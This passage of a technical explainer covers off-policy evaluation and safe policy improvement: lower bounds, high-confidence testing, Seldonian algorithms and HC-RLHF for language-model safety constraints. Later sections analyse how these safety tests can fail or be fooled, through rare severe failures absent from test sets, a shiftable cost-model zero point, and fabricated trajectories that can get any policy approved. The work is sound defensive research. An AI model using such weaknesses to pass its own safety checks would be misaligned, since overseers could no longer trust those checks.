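$$\hat V_{\mathrm{cap}}(\pi)-c\,\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)/n}.$$

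With $c=1.645$ and uncapped weights, this is the ordinary 95% bound from the table. In practice the analyst tunes $c$, so the learned policy's score isn't a confidence bound at any particular level.

*Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (2023) describes the penalty as keeping the new policy similar to the logging policy. It also covers a later variant by Wu and Wang, which penalizes the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much the two policies differ.

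### A bound for weighted importance sampling

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, select from a finite set by a lower bound built on weighted importance sampling. For any $x\ge2$, the bound holds with probability at least $1-2e^{-x}$:

$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\Big(B\,\big(\hat V_{\mathrm{WIS}}(\pi)-\varepsilon\big)_+-\sqrt{x/2n}\Big)_+,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{2(S+U)\Big(x+\tfrac12\ln\big(1+\tfrac SU\big)\Big)} .$$

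The subscript + means that negative numbers become zero. $S$ measures how much the normalized weights would change if the system had drawn the actions again, and $U$ is the average of $S$ given the contexts. The factor $B$ corrects for the estimator's bias. It equals 1 when the evaluated policy is the logging policy and falls as the two diverge. The last term accounts for the contexts being a random sample. The analyst computes these quantities by simulating actions from the logging policy, so the method needs the logging policy's probability for every action, including those it didn't take.

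The theorem covers one policy at a time and assumes that exactly one action per context earns a reward. It also doesn't account for how rare rewards are, because $S$ and $U$ depend only on the weights. For a deterministic policy in the running example, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.19 at the 95% level, so an estimate of 0.10 gives a lower bound of zero, which is valid but uninformative.

### Smoothing large weights

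Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, put the caution into the estimate itself. In terms of rewards, their estimator is

$$\hat V_\lambda(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1\lambda\ln(1+\lambda w_i r_i).$$

Large weighted rewards shrink proportionally much more than small ones. With $\lambda=0.01$, a rewarded record with weight 10 counts as 9.5 and one with weight 100 counts as 69. In the example above, A's estimate falls from 0.120 to 0.114 and B's from 0.150 to 0.104, so A now ranks higher.

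A lower bound follows in two steps. Each factor $1+\lambda w_ir_i$ has mean $1+\lambda V(\pi)\le e^{\lambda V(\pi)}$, and the records are independent, so

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda n\hat V_\lambda(\pi)}\big]=\mathbb E\Big[\prod_{i=1}^n(1+\lambda w_ir_i)\Big]\le e^{\lambda nV(\pi)} .$$

By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi)\ge\hat V_\lambda(\pi)-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

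The proof requires that rewards be nonnegative and that the analyst fix $\lambda$ in advance, but it doesn't require a normal approximation or a limit on the weights. The subtracted term is the same for every policy, so ranking by the bound gives the same order as ranking by $\hat V_\lambda$. To make the bounds hold for all $m$ candidates at once, the team replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/m$.

When policy A is one of forty candidates, $\lambda=0.04$ gives a lower bound of 0.084. The normal approximation with the same correction gives 0.087, so the exact guarantee lowers the bound by just 0.003. With $\lambda=0.01$, the bound is only 0.048.

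The regret limit has the same form as in the general proof. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi_*)-V(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;\lambda\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{(w_*r)^2}{1+\lambda w_*r}\right]+\frac{2\ln(2m/\delta)}{\lambda n},$$

where $w_*$ is the best policy's weight. Only the best policy's weights appear, and the number of candidates enters through its logarithm. For forty candidates and a best policy like A, the limit is about 0.07 even at the most favourable $\lambda$. That is more than half of A's value, so the formula explains what makes selection hard but promises little for a log of this size.

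Sakhi and colleagues turned a classification dataset into a log and used it to compare bounds. The table gives the gap between each bound and the true value, as a share of the true value.

| Records | Kuzborskij and colleagues | Empirical Bernstein, capped weights | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100% | 92% | 37% | 36% |
| 2,048 | 65% | 44% | 17% | 16% |
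| 16,384 | 26% | 14% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

Implicit exploration adds a small constant to every logging probability, which limits how large the weights can get. Logarithmic smoothing gives a bound that is provably at least as tight for the same $\lambda$, but the difference was small. Kuzborskij and colleagues found their own bound tighter than competing bounds, including on real data, so the ranking of older methods evidently depends on the problem.

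Sakhi and colleagues also tested selection in 110 scenarios built from 11 datasets. The four candidates were a flawed logging policy, an ideal policy and two policies learned from the log. Plain and weighted importance sampling sometimes picked a policy worse than the logging policy. The pessimistic methods never did, and one of them, logarithmic smoothing, found the best policy about as often as weighted importance sampling. However, the test had only four candidates, and one of them was safe by construction.

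### A bound that survives optimization

A learning algorithm searches infinitely many policies, so it can't give each one its own share of $\delta$. PAC-Bayes bounds, a tool from learning theory, treat a policy as a probability distribution $Q$ over simple rules: in each context the system draws a rule from $Q$ and follows it. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a reference distribution $P$, typically the one that reproduces the logging policy. For a version of the smoothed estimator that is linear in the policy, Sakhi and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

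$$V(\pi_Q)\;\ge\;\hat V_{\lambda,\mathrm{lin}}(\pi_Q)-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$. If $P$ assigns equal probability to forty rules and $Q$ puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is $\ln 40$, which gives exactly the correction for forty candidates.

The bound holds for every $Q$ simultaneously, so it remains valid for the policy that maximizes it on the same data. On average over 200 scenarios, the learned policies achieved 37% of the largest possible improvement over the logging policy, and the bound guaranteed 26%. Policies learned with an implicit-exploration bound were about as good but had a weaker guarantee.

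*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) points out two limitations. The variance-like term in the theory doesn't vanish even if the logging policy is optimal. The result also covers only a single batch of data, whereas many systems retrain on all past data whenever a new batch arrives. The paper proposes a sequential algorithm that addresses both limitations.

### Staying close to the logging policy

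Saito and Nomura combine two corrections for the search that failed in their experiments. The first replaces the validation score with a lower bound based on Student's t-distribution, by default at the 90% level. Like the normal bound, it assumes that the average weighted reward is roughly normal, and it holds for only one policy at a time, so the best score after 1,000 trials isn't a valid bound.

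The second correction mixes each candidate $\hat\pi_t$ with the logging policy $\mu$:

$$\pi_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,\hat\pi_t+\alpha_t\,\mu,\qquad \alpha_t=\alpha_0+(1-\alpha_0)\Big(\frac tT\Big)^{\gamma}\,\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^t s_k .$$

The score $s_k$ is 1 if the logging policy did significantly better than the candidate in trial $k$, −1 if it did significantly worse, and 0 otherwise. The search starts from $\alpha_0=\tfrac12$. It ends at the logging policy if every score is 1, and with no mixing if every score is −1.

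With the near-optimal logging policy, the corrected search avoided the ordinary search's large loss. Removing one correction at a time showed that the lower bound improved the final value by 1.6% and mixing improved it by 23.6%. This comparison used only the near-optimal logging policy, where imitation should help most. With uniformly random logging, mixing slowed the search, but the search still found a much better policy than the logging policy.

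Mixing shrinks losses and gains by the same proportion. It multiplies both the estimated gain over the logging policy and its standard error by $1-\alpha$, so a test against the logging policy is no more likely to pass.

### Designing a candidate to pass a later test

To improve the odds of passing, a policy has to depart from the logging policy by different amounts for different people. Inference-aware policy optimization, the method of Bastani and colleagues that trades expected gain against expected test result, calculates these amounts. The test result is the z-score, the estimated gain divided by its standard error. (High-confidence policy improvement also searches for a candidate that it predicts will pass.)

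In the case of one treatment and a control, let $\tau_i$ be the treatment's expected effect on person $i$ and $\eta_i$ the variance of the importance-weighted estimate of that effect. For $N$ people, the best compromises treat person $i$ with probability

$$\mu_i+\frac{\zeta N\tau_i}{2\eta_i},\quad\text{cut off at 0 and 1},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the logging policy's probability of treatment. The policy moves furthest for people with large, precisely measurable effects. As $\zeta$ rises from zero, the expected z-score stays constant until someone's probability reaches 0 or 1, and only then does the conflict between gain and z-score begin. Except for the policy with the highest expected value, all the best compromises are random for at least some people.

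The highest possible expected z-score is $\sqrt{\sum_i\tau_i^2/\eta_i}$. Suppose two equally large groups benefit equally from a treatment that the log assigned by a coin flip, and outcomes are centred on zero but have ten times the standard deviation in one group. The best z-score is then about five times that of a policy that treats everyone. Bastani and colleagues suggest setting $\zeta$ just below $2g/z_{\min}^2$ to reach a gain $g$ with a z-score of at least $z_{\min}$. They also note that if the means and variances were known, a variance penalty like POEM's would select a policy from the same set of compromises.

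Bastani and colleagues tried the inference-aware method on a large trial of flu vaccination reminders, which randomly assigned patients to one of 22 text messages or a control condition. A model fitted to about 475,000 patients predicted that sending each patient the best message would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. The importance-weighted estimate on 203,000 other patients was an increase of 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. A policy from the inference-aware method had the same estimated increase but was significant at the 95% level, and a more cautious one with half the increase was significant at the 99% level. However, they identified these two policies by their results on the test data. They advise fixing a single policy before testing, and the example would be more convincing if they had done so.

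In simulated refugee data, where the truth was known, no policy passed when no gain was possible. When small gains were possible, the inference-aware method found policies that passed at the 99% level, but the policy with the highest predicted value did not.

### Leaving uncertain cases to the baseline

A policy can also decline to decide. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, study choices between two treatments, where a policy may abstain for some people. In training, an abstention earns the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus $p$, so abstaining pays when the treatments differ by less than $2p$. The algorithm works as follows:

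1. On half of the training data, find the policy with the highest estimate and every policy whose estimate is close to it.
2. Make each of these policies abstain wherever it disagrees with the leader.
3. On the other half, pick the version with the highest estimate, including the bonus.

If good policies disagree about how to treat a person, the data probably can't show which treatment is better for that person. When the logging probabilities are known, the regret falls roughly in proportion to $1/(pn)$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$. This faster rate holds only if the bonus is counted as part of the policy's value.

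The algorithm uses the existing baseline for all abstentions, which makes the policy deployable. It does this for several values of $p$, tests the resulting candidates on reserved data with a correction for their number, and returns the first that passes. In more than 2,000 synthetic runs, the rate of harmful choices stayed at or below the intended 5%. With 1,000 or more records, the method found improvements more often than its competitors and gained more value. With 500 or fewer, testing only the policy with the highest estimate worked better. The correction may explain part of this, because testing five candidates instead of one makes each margin about 40% wider.

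### When caution costs value

Choosing by lower bound does worse when the best policy also has the least certain estimate. Suppose policy B's true click rate in the earlier example is 0.15, while A's is still 0.12. Choosing by the ordinary bound then selects B in only about 30% of logs, compared with 77% when choosing by estimate.

| True click rate of B (A has 0.12) | Average regret, choosing by estimate | Average regret, choosing by lower bound |
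|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.15 | 0.007 | 0.021 |

Choosing by the lower bound helps if large departures from the current system are usually mistakes, as they are when the system is already well tuned. If the log comes from a random or badly tuned system, the better policies may be those that depart from it. The team can then collect more data instead of relying on the choice of margin. If the portal took B's favoured actions with probability 0.10 instead of 0.01, a new log of the same size would reduce B's standard error from 0.039 to 0.012.

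## One candidate and one safety test

When a lower bound has helped to select a policy, that policy needs a second check on records not used to select it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a method built around this check. The method searches a small part of the log for a policy that is likely to pass, then tests only that policy on the rest. It was developed for sequences of decisions, so the unit of data is the trajectory.

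The user fixes a baseline value $\rho$ and an error rate $\delta$ in advance. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the other four fifths in a test set.
2. Search the training set for a single candidate policy.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's value from the test set, at level $1-\delta$.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least $\rho$. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

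The bound holds at its stated confidence level because the test trajectories had no influence on the choice of candidate. In his dissertation, Thomas describes trying a simpler version that used the whole log both to pick the policy with the highest lower bound and to test it. The error rates of this version were far too high.

The procedure returns a policy worse than the baseline with probability at most $\delta$, but a policy that it returns may be good with probability less than $1-\delta$. If most candidates are bad, a large share of those that pass can be bad too, as with the false discoveries among website experiments. Thomas later renamed the method "safe policy improvement" because the old name wrongly implied that the method delivers an improvement with high confidence.

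### Searching for a policy that will pass

Any learning algorithm can supply the candidate, but a policy with a high estimate may have too wide a margin to pass. Thomas and colleagues therefore use the training set to predict the result of the later test. Let $m$ be the number of test trajectories and $\hat L_m(\pi)$ the lower bound that the training data predict for a test of that size. The search maximizes

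$$f(\pi)=\begin{cases}\hat V_{\mathrm{WIS}}(\pi) & \text{if } \hat L_m(\pi)\ge\rho,\\[2pt] \hat L_m(\pi) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A policy that is likely to pass is scored by its estimated value, and any other policy is scored by its predicted bound. The search looks for the policy with the highest estimated value among those likely to pass. If it finds none, it returns the one predicted to come closest to passing.

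The portal's log of 10,000 visits is split into 2,000 training records and 8,000 test records. Suppose the baseline is 0.10 and a deterministic rule has an estimate of 0.13 in the training set. Its 95% lower bound from those 2,000 records is 0.088, but the bound predicted for 8,000 records is 0.109, which is above the baseline, so its score is about 0.13. A rule with an estimate of 0.115 has a predicted bound of 0.095, which is below the baseline, so its score is 0.095.

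The winner's curse still affects the search. If all forty rules have a true click rate of 0.10, the highest estimate in the training set averages 0.148. The predicted bound for the rule with that estimate is then about 0.126, so the engineers would expect it to pass easily, yet it passes only about 5% of the time. This overfitting doesn't break the guarantee, but it wastes the safety test on a rule that will probably fail.

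To limit it, Thomas and colleagues mix each new policy, with share $\alpha$, with the initial policy $\pi_0$, much as Saito and Nomura mix theirs with the logging policy. With $\alpha=0.5$, an action that $\pi_0$ takes 40% of the time has a probability between 20% and 70% in the mixed policy. The algorithm chooses $\alpha$ by cross-validation within the training set. For each value of $\alpha$, it divides the training set into up to 20 folds, searches for the best mixed policy on all but one, and computes $f$ for that policy on the remaining fold. It averages these scores over the folds, keeps the $\alpha$ with the highest average, and repeats the search on the whole training set.

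Mixing also reduces the largest importance weights, especially in long episodes. If $\pi_0$ picks among four actions at random for ten steps, a deterministic policy can have a weight of $4^{10}$, or about a million. Mixing it half and half with $\pi_0$ at each step lowers the maximum to $2.5^{10}$, or about 9,500.

### Three lower bounds

Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to compute the bound. All of them start from the importance-weighted returns $X_1,\dots,X_n$.

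The concentration inequality cuts off every weighted return at a threshold $c$. With $\bar X_c$ and $S_c^2$ as the mean and sample variance after the cut, the lower bound is

$$\bar X_c-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\,S_c^2}{n}}-\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Cutting off large returns can only lower the expected value, so the bound remains valid. A low threshold $c$ discards real reward, while a high one increases the last term. The algorithm chooses $c$ using one twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest.

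Student's t-test gives the ordinary bound, which assumes that the average of the uncut returns is approximately normal. The third method, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa), draws 2,000 new samples from the observed returns, with replacement, and uses the spread of their means. It adjusts for skewness, but assumes that resampling the log closely imitates collecting new logs.

Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm safe when it uses the concentration inequality and "semi-safe" when it uses either of the other two bounds. They compared the bounds on 20 to 2,000 draws from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail. The table gives the error rates. Its last column gives the margin for a deterministic policy with an estimate of 0.12 from the portal's 8,000 test records.

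| Bound | Assumption about the returns | Error rate (5% allowed) | Margin below the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | Independent and never negative | 0% | 0.045 |
| t-test | Average is close to normal | Below 5%, rising towards it with more data | 0.020 |
| Bootstrap | Resampling imitates new data | About 5% | about 0.02 |

The concentration inequality would need about 30,000 records to match the margin the t-test gets from 8,000. In a longer run of the same simulation, Thomas's dissertation found that the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%. The simulation was also fairly mild, since the gamma distribution has a skewness of 1.4, while the weighted rewards of a deterministic policy in the running example have a skewness of about 10.

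### Results from 2015

One test problem was Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The baseline was the estimated value of the initial policy, and $\delta$ was 0.05. With 50 trajectories, the concentration inequality never resulted in a change of policy. The inequality produced safe improvements with 900 trajectories, or 400 with the cross-validated mixing. The t-test needed less data, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three methods found an optimal policy.

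Mixing helped mostly when data were scarce or the bound came from the concentration inequality. In a small grid problem in the dissertation, with 700 trajectories and a bootstrap bound, mixing made the policies slightly worse, probably because overfitting was no longer a problem and the restriction ruled out good policies.

The rate of wrongly accepted policies was below 0.6% on Mountain Car, and no errors occurred in the grid problem or in a simulation based on a large company's advertising data. These rates are within the allowed 5%, but they may be weak evidence that the bounds are reliable. An error requires a candidate worse than the baseline, and such candidates were probably uncommon because the initial policies left room for improvement. A harder test would start from a nearly optimal policy. The advertising results also came from only ten trials.

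### Repeating the procedure

Daedalus, a second algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, runs the procedure in rounds. In each round it collects new trajectories with the best policy accepted so far, adds one fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set, and looks for a new candidate. Whenever it accepts a policy, it empties the test set.

The error rate $\delta$ applies to each round. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to $k\delta$, the figure already in Thomas's dissertation. At $\delta=0.05$, the limit for ten rounds is 50% instead of 10%. If the rounds were independent, the limit would be $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. But all rounds share the training set, and the erratum does not settle whether the lower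 figure holds. A team that wants a total risk of at most 5% over ten rounds can test each candidate at the 0.5% level.

Emptying the test set discards data, so the experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps it. Later candidates then depend indirectly on the test data, because the first test determines which policy collects the next trajectories, and those trajectories influence the next candidate. The algorithm tests that candidate partly on the old test data. The variant also uses the test data to estimate which accepted policy is best. Thomas and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small, since each test reveals little more than a yes or no, and the growing test set gives much tighter bounds. Their argument is plausible, but once the policy has changed, the proof covers only the original version.

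Collecting data with better policies did improve returns. On Mountain Car with 200 trajectories and either of the approximate bounds, the single-round procedure reached an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. The portal's engineers can't do this because their log is fixed.

### Seldonian algorithms

The same design works for requirements other than a policy's value. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), proposed a general framework and named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines one or more functions $g_i$ that are positive when a solution is unacceptable, and sets an error rate $\delta_i$ for each. An algorithm $A$ is Seldonian if

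$$\Pr\big(g_i(A(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta_i\quad\text{for every } i,$$

where returning no solution counts as acceptable. High-confidence policy improvement is the special case $g(\pi)=\rho-V(\pi)$. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) classes the 2015 algorithms as Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian, the second term covering versions that rely on an approximation such as the t-test.

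One experiment used entrance exam scores to predict students' grades during their first three semesters. According to an overview from UMass Amherst, the data covered 43,303 students, and the standard methods used for comparison were linear regression, a neural network and a random forest. A university could use such predictions to filter applicants. Predictions can be accurate overall but too high for men and too low for women, so the user might require the two groups' average errors to differ by at most 0.05 grade points. The test needs no importance weights, because a prediction doesn't change the student's grade. If the test set contained four fifths of the students, half of them women, and individual errors had a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin would be only about 0.014 grade points.

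The other experiment concerned insulin doses for people with diabetes. The user can define dangerously low blood sugar as the undesirable behaviour, as Thomas explained in an announcement from UMass Amherst. The algorithm then tries to improve blood sugar control without making such episodes more common. The group wasn't ready to test it on real people, according to Stanford News' *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors*. A statistical guarantee covers only the harms the user wrote down, so a treatment algorithm would still need medical oversight, as the NeurIPS meta-review of *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) pointed out.

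One candidate can be tested against several constraints without a correction for multiple comparisons, because it must pass every test. Suppose there are five constraints, each tested at the 5% level. A candidate that violates one of them can be returned only if it wrongly passes that constraint's test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The chance of returning an unacceptable solution therefore stays at or below 5%. If a team instead tests five bad candidates and accepts any that passes, each candidate is another chance for error, and the risk can reach 25%.

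Extra constraints make it harder for a good solution to pass. A solution with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing all of them. The grade requirement above already consists of two constraints, since the difference between the groups must be at most 0.05 and at least −0.05.

### An application to language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to fine-tuning language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce responses that score well on a reward model, which is itself trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. The constraint is that the average cost must not exceed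 a threshold $\tau$.

In training, the method maximizes reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost below $\tau$. The estimate adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean:

$$K=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of samples in a training batch, $n_s$ is the size of the test set, and $t$ is the multiplier from Student's t-distribution. The search evaluates many models on the same data, so Chittepu and colleagues inflate the margin with the factors 4 and 2, which they chose by experiment. The finished model then answers a reserved set of prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is too high, the method returns no solution and the team can keep the base model.

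The candidate generates its own responses to the test prompts, so this test needs no importance weights either. That may be why a small test set was enough in one experiment, where Chittepu and colleagues used 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test.

One experiment measured the failure rate by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with $\delta=0.1$ and $\tau=0$. Every candidate passed, and none was unsafe on a large held-out set. If the 30 trials were independent, zero failures would rule out a failure rate above about 9.5% at 95% confidence, barely below the allowed 10%. Because no candidate was unsafe, the experiment also didn't show whether the test would stop an unsafe model.

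A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has the same kind of constraint but no safety test. The experiment ran each method once per threshold on a model with 3 billion parameters. Both produced safe models at thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF did so at −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. For helpfulness, it preferred HC-RLHF 55 times and Safe RLHF 30 times, with 15 ties. For harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

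The guarantee covers the cost model's average score on prompts like those in the test set, not the score of each response. If 99% of responses had a cost of −5 and 1% had a cost of 100, the average would be about −4 and the model could pass at $\tau=0$. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the guarantee can weaken if users change how they phrase harmful requests.

The zero point of the cost scale is a further weakness. The cost model learns only from differences between two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the costs would fit the data equally well. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, but HC-RLHF leaves these out. A negative average cost therefore doesn't by itself show that the responses are harmless. (The published algorithm also compares the bound with zero for every $\tau$, while the proof requires subtracting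 $\tau$ first.)

### Objections and replies

A procedure that nearly always refuses to return a policy, reporting "No Solution Found" instead, is safe but useless. Conservative policy iteration, an older algorithm by Kakade and Langford, will probably find an improvement if the current policy is far enough from optimal, and the amount of data it needs is known in advance. But that amount is impractical. In the grid problem, it needed more trajectories to change the policy once than Daedalus2 needed to get close to the best policy. A procedure that works with a realistic amount of logged data will sometimes have to refuse. A refusal doesn't show that the candidate was bad, and a team that responds by lowering the baseline or raising $\delta$ loses the guarantee.

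**An uncertain baseline.** The 2015 experiments treat an estimated baseline as exact, a practice Cho and colleagues criticize. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) splits the error rate between a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the baseline, giving each $\delta/2$, and requires the lower bound to exceed the upper bound. This test is valid but conservative. A deterministic rule with an estimate of 0.12 from 8,000 test records would need an estimated gain over the logging policy of about 0.031 to pass, compared with about 0.019 when testing the difference directly, as Cho and colleagues do.

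When weights are heavy-tailed, a few records carry huge weights and the t-test's normal approximation fails, but a lower bound on value usually errs on the cautious side. For example, the earlier policy favours an action that the system logged with probability 0.001. In a log of 10,000 records, its estimate rests on about one rewarded match. The 95% lower bound exceeds the true value only when there are at least five rewarded matches, which happens in about 0.4% of logs.

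With constraints on harm, the error goes the other way. If the same records contained a rare harm instead of a reward, 37% of logs would show no harm. In those logs, the t-test's upper bound would be zero, so the test would approve the policy at any threshold. The language-model test has a similar gap, because a severe failure on one prompt in 4,000 would be absent from 37% of test sets of that size. An inequality that uses a known maximum harm, such as Hoeffding's, avoids this problem but gives much wider bounds.

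**Changing conditions.** All these guarantees assume that the future resembles the log. Chandak and colleagues instead assume that each policy's value follows a smooth trend. Their method estimates how the candidate would have performed in each past episode, fits a curve to those estimates and extends it into the future. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly flips the signs of the curve's errors at random and refits the curve to each altered history. They tested the method on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often each approach deployed a policy worse than the existing one, against a target of 5%.

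| Speed of change | Forecast and safety test | Safety test that assumes no change | Forecast without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The ordinary safety test did worst when conditions changed slowly. Fast changes made the estimates noisier and the margins wider, so fewer candidates passed. The forecasting method came close to its target, but it can't handle sudden breaks or changes that the policy itself causes. It also achieved somewhat less improvement when conditions were stable.

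**Corrupted data.** Logs contain mistakes, and some may contain deliberate fabrications. Ozisik and Thomas, in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, calculate how much damage $k$ false trajectories can do when added to $n$ real ones. For importance weighting with Hoeffding's inequality, they can raise the lower bound by at most

$$w_{\max}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}+\frac{k}{n+k}\right),$$

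where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. In the running example, with 8,000 test records and weights of at most 10, one false record raises the bound by at most 0.0013. For ten-step episodes with four actions chosen at random, the largest weight is about a million, and one false trajectory can raise the bound by more than 130. Since no value exceeds 1, that single trajectory could get any policy approved.

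Ozisik and Thomas propose a more robust algorithm for users who know an upper limit on the number of false trajectories. The algorithm caps the weights, and a formula gives the cap that keeps the damage below a chosen level. Limiting the effect of one false trajectory among 8,000 to 0.01 would require a cap of about 80. Capping also lowers the estimates of good policies that depend on large weights, so more of them fail the test.

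## Testing several candidates at once

A team can use the training set to choose one candidate for the safety test, but if that candidate fails, the team has nothing to deploy, even if another would have passed. The team can instead test several candidates on the same reserved records and deploy any that passes, but each one then needs a wider margin.

### The union bound

Suppose the team fixes $m$ candidates and computes a lower bound $L_j$ for each from the test data, at level $1-\delta/m$ instead of $1-\delta$. Each bound exceeds its policy's true value with probability at most $\delta/m$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

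$$\Pr\big(L_j>V(\pi_j)\text{ for some }j\big)\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^m\Pr\big(L_j>V(\pi_j)\big)\;\le\;m\cdot\frac{\delta}{m}=\delta .$$

The proof adds probabilities rather than multiplying them, so the estimates don't need to be independent. If similar candidates tend to fail together, the sum counts the same logs more than once, so the true risk is below $\delta$.

The proof also holds however the team chooses. With $\delta=0.05$, all $m$ bounds are correct together in at least 95% of logs, so the chosen candidate's bound is correct in those logs too. The team can look at every result and then take the policy with the highest estimate, the highest bound or the lowest running cost.

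With 100 candidates, each gets an error rate of 0.0005, which raises the critical value from 1.64 to 3.29. In the running example, the margin grows from 0.016 to 0.033. The best of 100 equally good policies has an average estimate of 0.125, so its corrected lower bound averages 0.092, which is below the true value of 0.10. The ordinary bound averaged 0.109. A policy now needs 133 rewarded matches instead of 117 to show that it is better than 0.10.

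The correction relies on the normal approximation far out in the tail, where it is least accurate. A policy worth 0.10 gets 133 or more rewarded matches with probability 0.0009, not 0.0005, so the chance that at least one of 100 independent candidates with that value would do so is about 8%. Requiring 135 matches brings this risk back below 5%.

As with a single candidate, the list of candidates must not depend on the test data. If ten rules fail and the engineers add five variants of the one that came closest to passing, correcting for fifteen candidates isn't enough, because they would have added different variants if the log had been different. The correction has to cover every variant they might have tried.

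### Holm's method and fixed-order tests

Sture Holm's 1979 step-down method applies the union bound repeatedly. A candidate's p-value is the chance of a result at least as good as the observed one if the policy were no better than the baseline. The method compares the smallest p-value with $\delta/m$, the next smallest with $\delta/(m-1)$, and so on, until a candidate fails because its p-value exceeds the threshold.

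To see why this is valid, suppose $m_0$ of the candidates are no better than the baseline. If any of them pass, only real improvements have passed before the first one does, so at least $m_0$ candidates remain at that point and its p-value is at most $\delta/m_0$. By the union bound, the probability that any of the $m_0$ candidates has a p-value this small is at most $\delta$.

Holm's method passes every candidate that Bonferroni passes and sometimes more. Its first step is the same as Bonferroni's, so it passes none when Bonferroni passes none. It helps when the team prefers a policy other than the one with the smallest p-value. In the earlier choice between changing what one group of visitors sees and changing it for both, suppose the estimated gains are 2.5 and 1.8 standard errors, with p-values of 0.006 and 0.036. Bonferroni compares both p-values with 0.025 and passes only the first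 policy. Holm's method then compares the second with 0.05, so the team may deploy the change for both groups, which has the larger estimated gain. However, Holm's method only determines whether each candidate passes, and the team can't use its relaxed thresholds to report higher lower bounds.

Fixed-order testing avoids the correction. The team ranks the candidates before seeing the test data, then tests each in turn at the full level $\delta$ until one fails. A false pass requires the first bad candidate on the list to pass, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The order matters a great deal, because if a policy with no gain comes first, a good policy behind it is tested only 5% of the time at $\delta = 0.05$.

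*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) suggests learning the order from a separate part of the data. It also describes a more general scheme that gives each candidate a share of $\delta$. When a candidate passes, its share goes to others according to a plan fixed in advance. Holm's method and fixed-order testing are special cases of this scheme.

### When candidates resemble each other

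The union bound is wasteful for near-copies because it ignores the overlap in their errors. The team can account for the overlap by finding the number $c$ that satisfies

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{j}Z_j\le c\Big)=1-\delta,$$

where $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ are normal errors, in standard errors, with the same correlations as the estimates. To compute $c$, the team estimates the correlations from the records, simulates many sets of correlated errors, and takes the 95th percentile of the largest error in each set. Each policy's lower bound is then its estimate minus $c$ standard errors.

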